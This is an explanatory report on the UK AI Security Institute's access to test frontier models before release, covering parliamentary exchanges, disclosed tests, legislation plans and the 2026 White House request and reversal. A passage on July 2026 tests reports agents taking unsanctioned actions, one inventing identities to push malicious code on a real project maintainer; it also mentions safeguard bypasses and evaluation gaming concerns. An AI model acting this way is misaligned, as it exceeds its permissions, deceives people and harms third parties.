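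The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that it was "concerned by suggestions" that the Institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models. "If true", it said, this would undermine the Institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. The summary of the committee's report describes the reported difficulties as "if accurate, a major concern". The committee thought it worthwhile to test models that were already available, but did not accept this as a substitute for testing new ones before release.

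It asked the government to confirm which models the Institute had tested before deployment, what the tests involved and what they found. It also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had refused to. Greg Clark had raised this in his second question in the Commons, which Donelan had not really answered.

The committee then asked which models the Institute had been unable to access, and why. If any developers had refused access, the government "should name them" and give their reasons, because a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. Naming them would have risked losing co-operation that the Institute still needed. But publicity was one of the few ways the government could press companies under a voluntary arrangement, and by late May commercial secrecy was no longer a strong reason to stay silent about Gemini Ultra or Claude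 3, since both were on the market. The government's reply did not appear until 10 January 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025).

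## What happened to pre-release access after May 2024?

By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let the Institute test at least one model before its release. Access became fairly regular after that, but the public learned about it only piecemeal, and no law guaranteed it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American officials had tested them. Britain regained its access after lobbying Washington.

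### The first tests that companies disclosed

OpenAI stated in the documents for its o1 model that the Institute had tested it before release, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TIME. This was a quick change for Anthropic, which had left the Institute no time to test Claude 3 in March 2024.

TIME's profile also supports Hogarth's February 2024 claim. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that the Institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks that weren't already known. TIME presented this as news, although the Financial Times had named the model eleven months earlier. TIME's reporting was separate from the Financial Times's, though some of the same people may have spoken to both.

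Ilott and Leung wrote in their review of the Institute's first year that it had tested 16 models. TIME could identify three that the Institute had tested before launch. There may have been more, but the 16 also included models already on the market, such as those the Institute tested in April 2024.

### What kind of access was it?

TIME traces the arrangement to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let the government test their latest models before release. He announced this in June as "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, so they had to work out what it meant.

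The government first asked for the model weights. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. That November, Matt Clifford told the Commons committee that the government had not asked for weights. His statement is hard to reconcile with TIME's account of the request, unless he meant only what the government was asking for by then.

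The companies did compromise on secrecy, agreeing not to log the Institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. This was the "logging-free access" that Clifford had wanted. Some researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. Even with this access, the Institute was still testing models on the companies' own computers, without seeing inside the models.

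By 2026 the Institute could also test models with some of their protections turned off. In July it ran cyber security tests on AI agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after disabling the developers' filters for hacking requests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

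Mythos 5 had been in use since April, so this wasn't a pre-release test of that model. But it shows that the Institute could test versions that ordinary customers don't get. The Institute also named both models publicly, whereas in April 2024 it had used colours in place of model names.

### What ministers told Parliament

The government gave little information when it replied to the Commons committee's questions about access on 10 January 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it said that the Institute was working with multiple developers, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. It therefore seems not to have named the models or any company that had refused access. Commercial secrecy was a weak reason for withholding the names of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their developers had already disclosed the tests.

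According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the reply also said that the Institute was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after release. So at least some of the agreements were unfinished fourteen months after Bletchley.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The change doesn't seem to have affected access. In DSIT's press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would continue to work closely with the Institute on evaluating AI.

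Ministers preferred to give a total. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, said in a written answer of 28 October 2025 that the Institute had tested "over 30 models" since November 2023. That is about twice the first-year figure, but it combines tests done before and after release. A quick automated check of a public model could count the same as weeks of work on an unreleased one. Narayan repeated the figure in another answer six months later. Officials had probably reused the old number, though the Institute may have tested few new models since October.

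The later answer also states that the Institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". MPs had been asking about this since April 2024, but Narayan gave no example, so it is hard to tell how large the changes were or how often developers made them.

In January 2026 Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Michelle Donelan had used the same phrase with the Lords in February 2024, under a Conservative government.

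Ministers and officials did not always keep to this. A minister told the Lords in 2026 that the Institute "did test Mythos and Fable before they were launched". In July, eWeek reports, Narayan told Parliament that the Institute was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered in September that the Institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The government was apparently willing to name models when doing so made the arrangement look good.

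Public sources name at least seven models that the Institute tested before release:

| Model | Developer | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | Unnamed people speaking to journalists |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | The company's launch documents |
| o1 | OpenAI | The company's launch documents |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | A question in Parliament |
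| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | A minister in the Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | A Cabinet Office spokesperson |

All seven come from the three companies whose chief executives met Sunak in May 2023. Meta and xAI also took part in the Bletchley session, but neither appears here. Ministers' lists of co-operating companies usually begin with "including", so there may be others. Still, the private deal with three companies seems a better explanation of who gave access than the wider Bletchley agreement.

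### The promised law

In its January 2025 reply, the government also promised to consult on "highly targeted" legislation that would place "binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the consultation would appear "shortly" and cover how the law should define those systems.

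The same legislation would put the Institute on a statutory footing, so that it had its own basis in law. Ilott and Leung had called this a critical step towards giving the Institute "the power and independence required" for its work. But according to Wiggin, the government said the purpose was to strengthen the Institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration". Such a footing would make the Institute harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself let it demand access to a model. Only the binding requirements could do that, and neither law firm mentions compulsory testing among them.

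Ministers then moved away from this promise. When asked in July 2025 whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that it "will bring forward AI legislation", without saying whether this would include testing. Narayan answered a similar question in October by describing the voluntary system, and did not mention legislation. By April 2026 he was telling Parliament that nearly all AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach, existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. This is reasonable for most uses of AI, but it does little about a general-purpose model that is not yet in use.

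In the Lords, a peer argued that the Institute should have the power to delay or prevent a model's launch, citing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. The peer said that the Institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before their public launch, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister answered that the government had used the results to advise British companies and regulators about the risks. So early testing can be useful even without a veto, because it gives others time to prepare. But if the peer's account is right, it also shows the limits of a voluntary system, since Anthropic could still decide to launch after the Institute had found serious problems.

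Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. As of August, though, the government had not committed to replacing voluntary testing, according to eWeek. That is weaker than its position in January 2025.

Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The government's legal plans at the time concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. Woollacott reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (2026) that the government was considering how to use the bill to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Planned amendments would also tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related breaches. These measures deal with AI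 systems already in use and don't oblige developers to submit models for testing.

### Why did the White House step in?

The first sign of trouble came in June 2026, when the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption, and the US government answered "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

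Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. It did not give the Institute access beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised by ITPro. ITPro says this was the first Anthropic model the Institute had not tested before release, but the Institute had not tested Claude 3 before release either. According to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

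The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and pointed to the Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra the week before. It added that AI risks "do not stop at national borders".

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

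A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for models that are good at finding security flaws, because the government would want to fix its own systems first. The delay might be short, but the time between finishing a model and releasing it can be short too. If American officials use most of that time, the Institute may get the model too late to influence the launch.

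The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". The Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so the second claim can be true only if American testers had gone first with that model too. The nationality argument is stronger, at least in writing, because the Bletchley statement gave governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries". The White House was asking for little more than that.

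It is less clear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did and calls the request an order. The model had launched more than three weeks before Politico's report, but the request may be older than the report. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The US government probably had a part in the decision.

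The request may also have covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reads Politico's report this way. If so, the Institute had already lost its chance to test these models before release when the news came out.

TIME had raised this possibility in January 2025. The American AI Safety Institute had signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and TIME suggested that it might be better placed than the British institute to secure sole access to the most powerful models. TIME also suggested that the British institute's main attraction might be its distance from the political uncertainty in Washington.

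### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story, said American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

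Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that testing would continue. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Neither Stan nor The Straits Times mentions a written agreement for the deal, or explains whether American officials would still test models before the Institute did. Butcher writes that the deal also restored access to Google DeepMind's models, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

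Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" the Institute would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".
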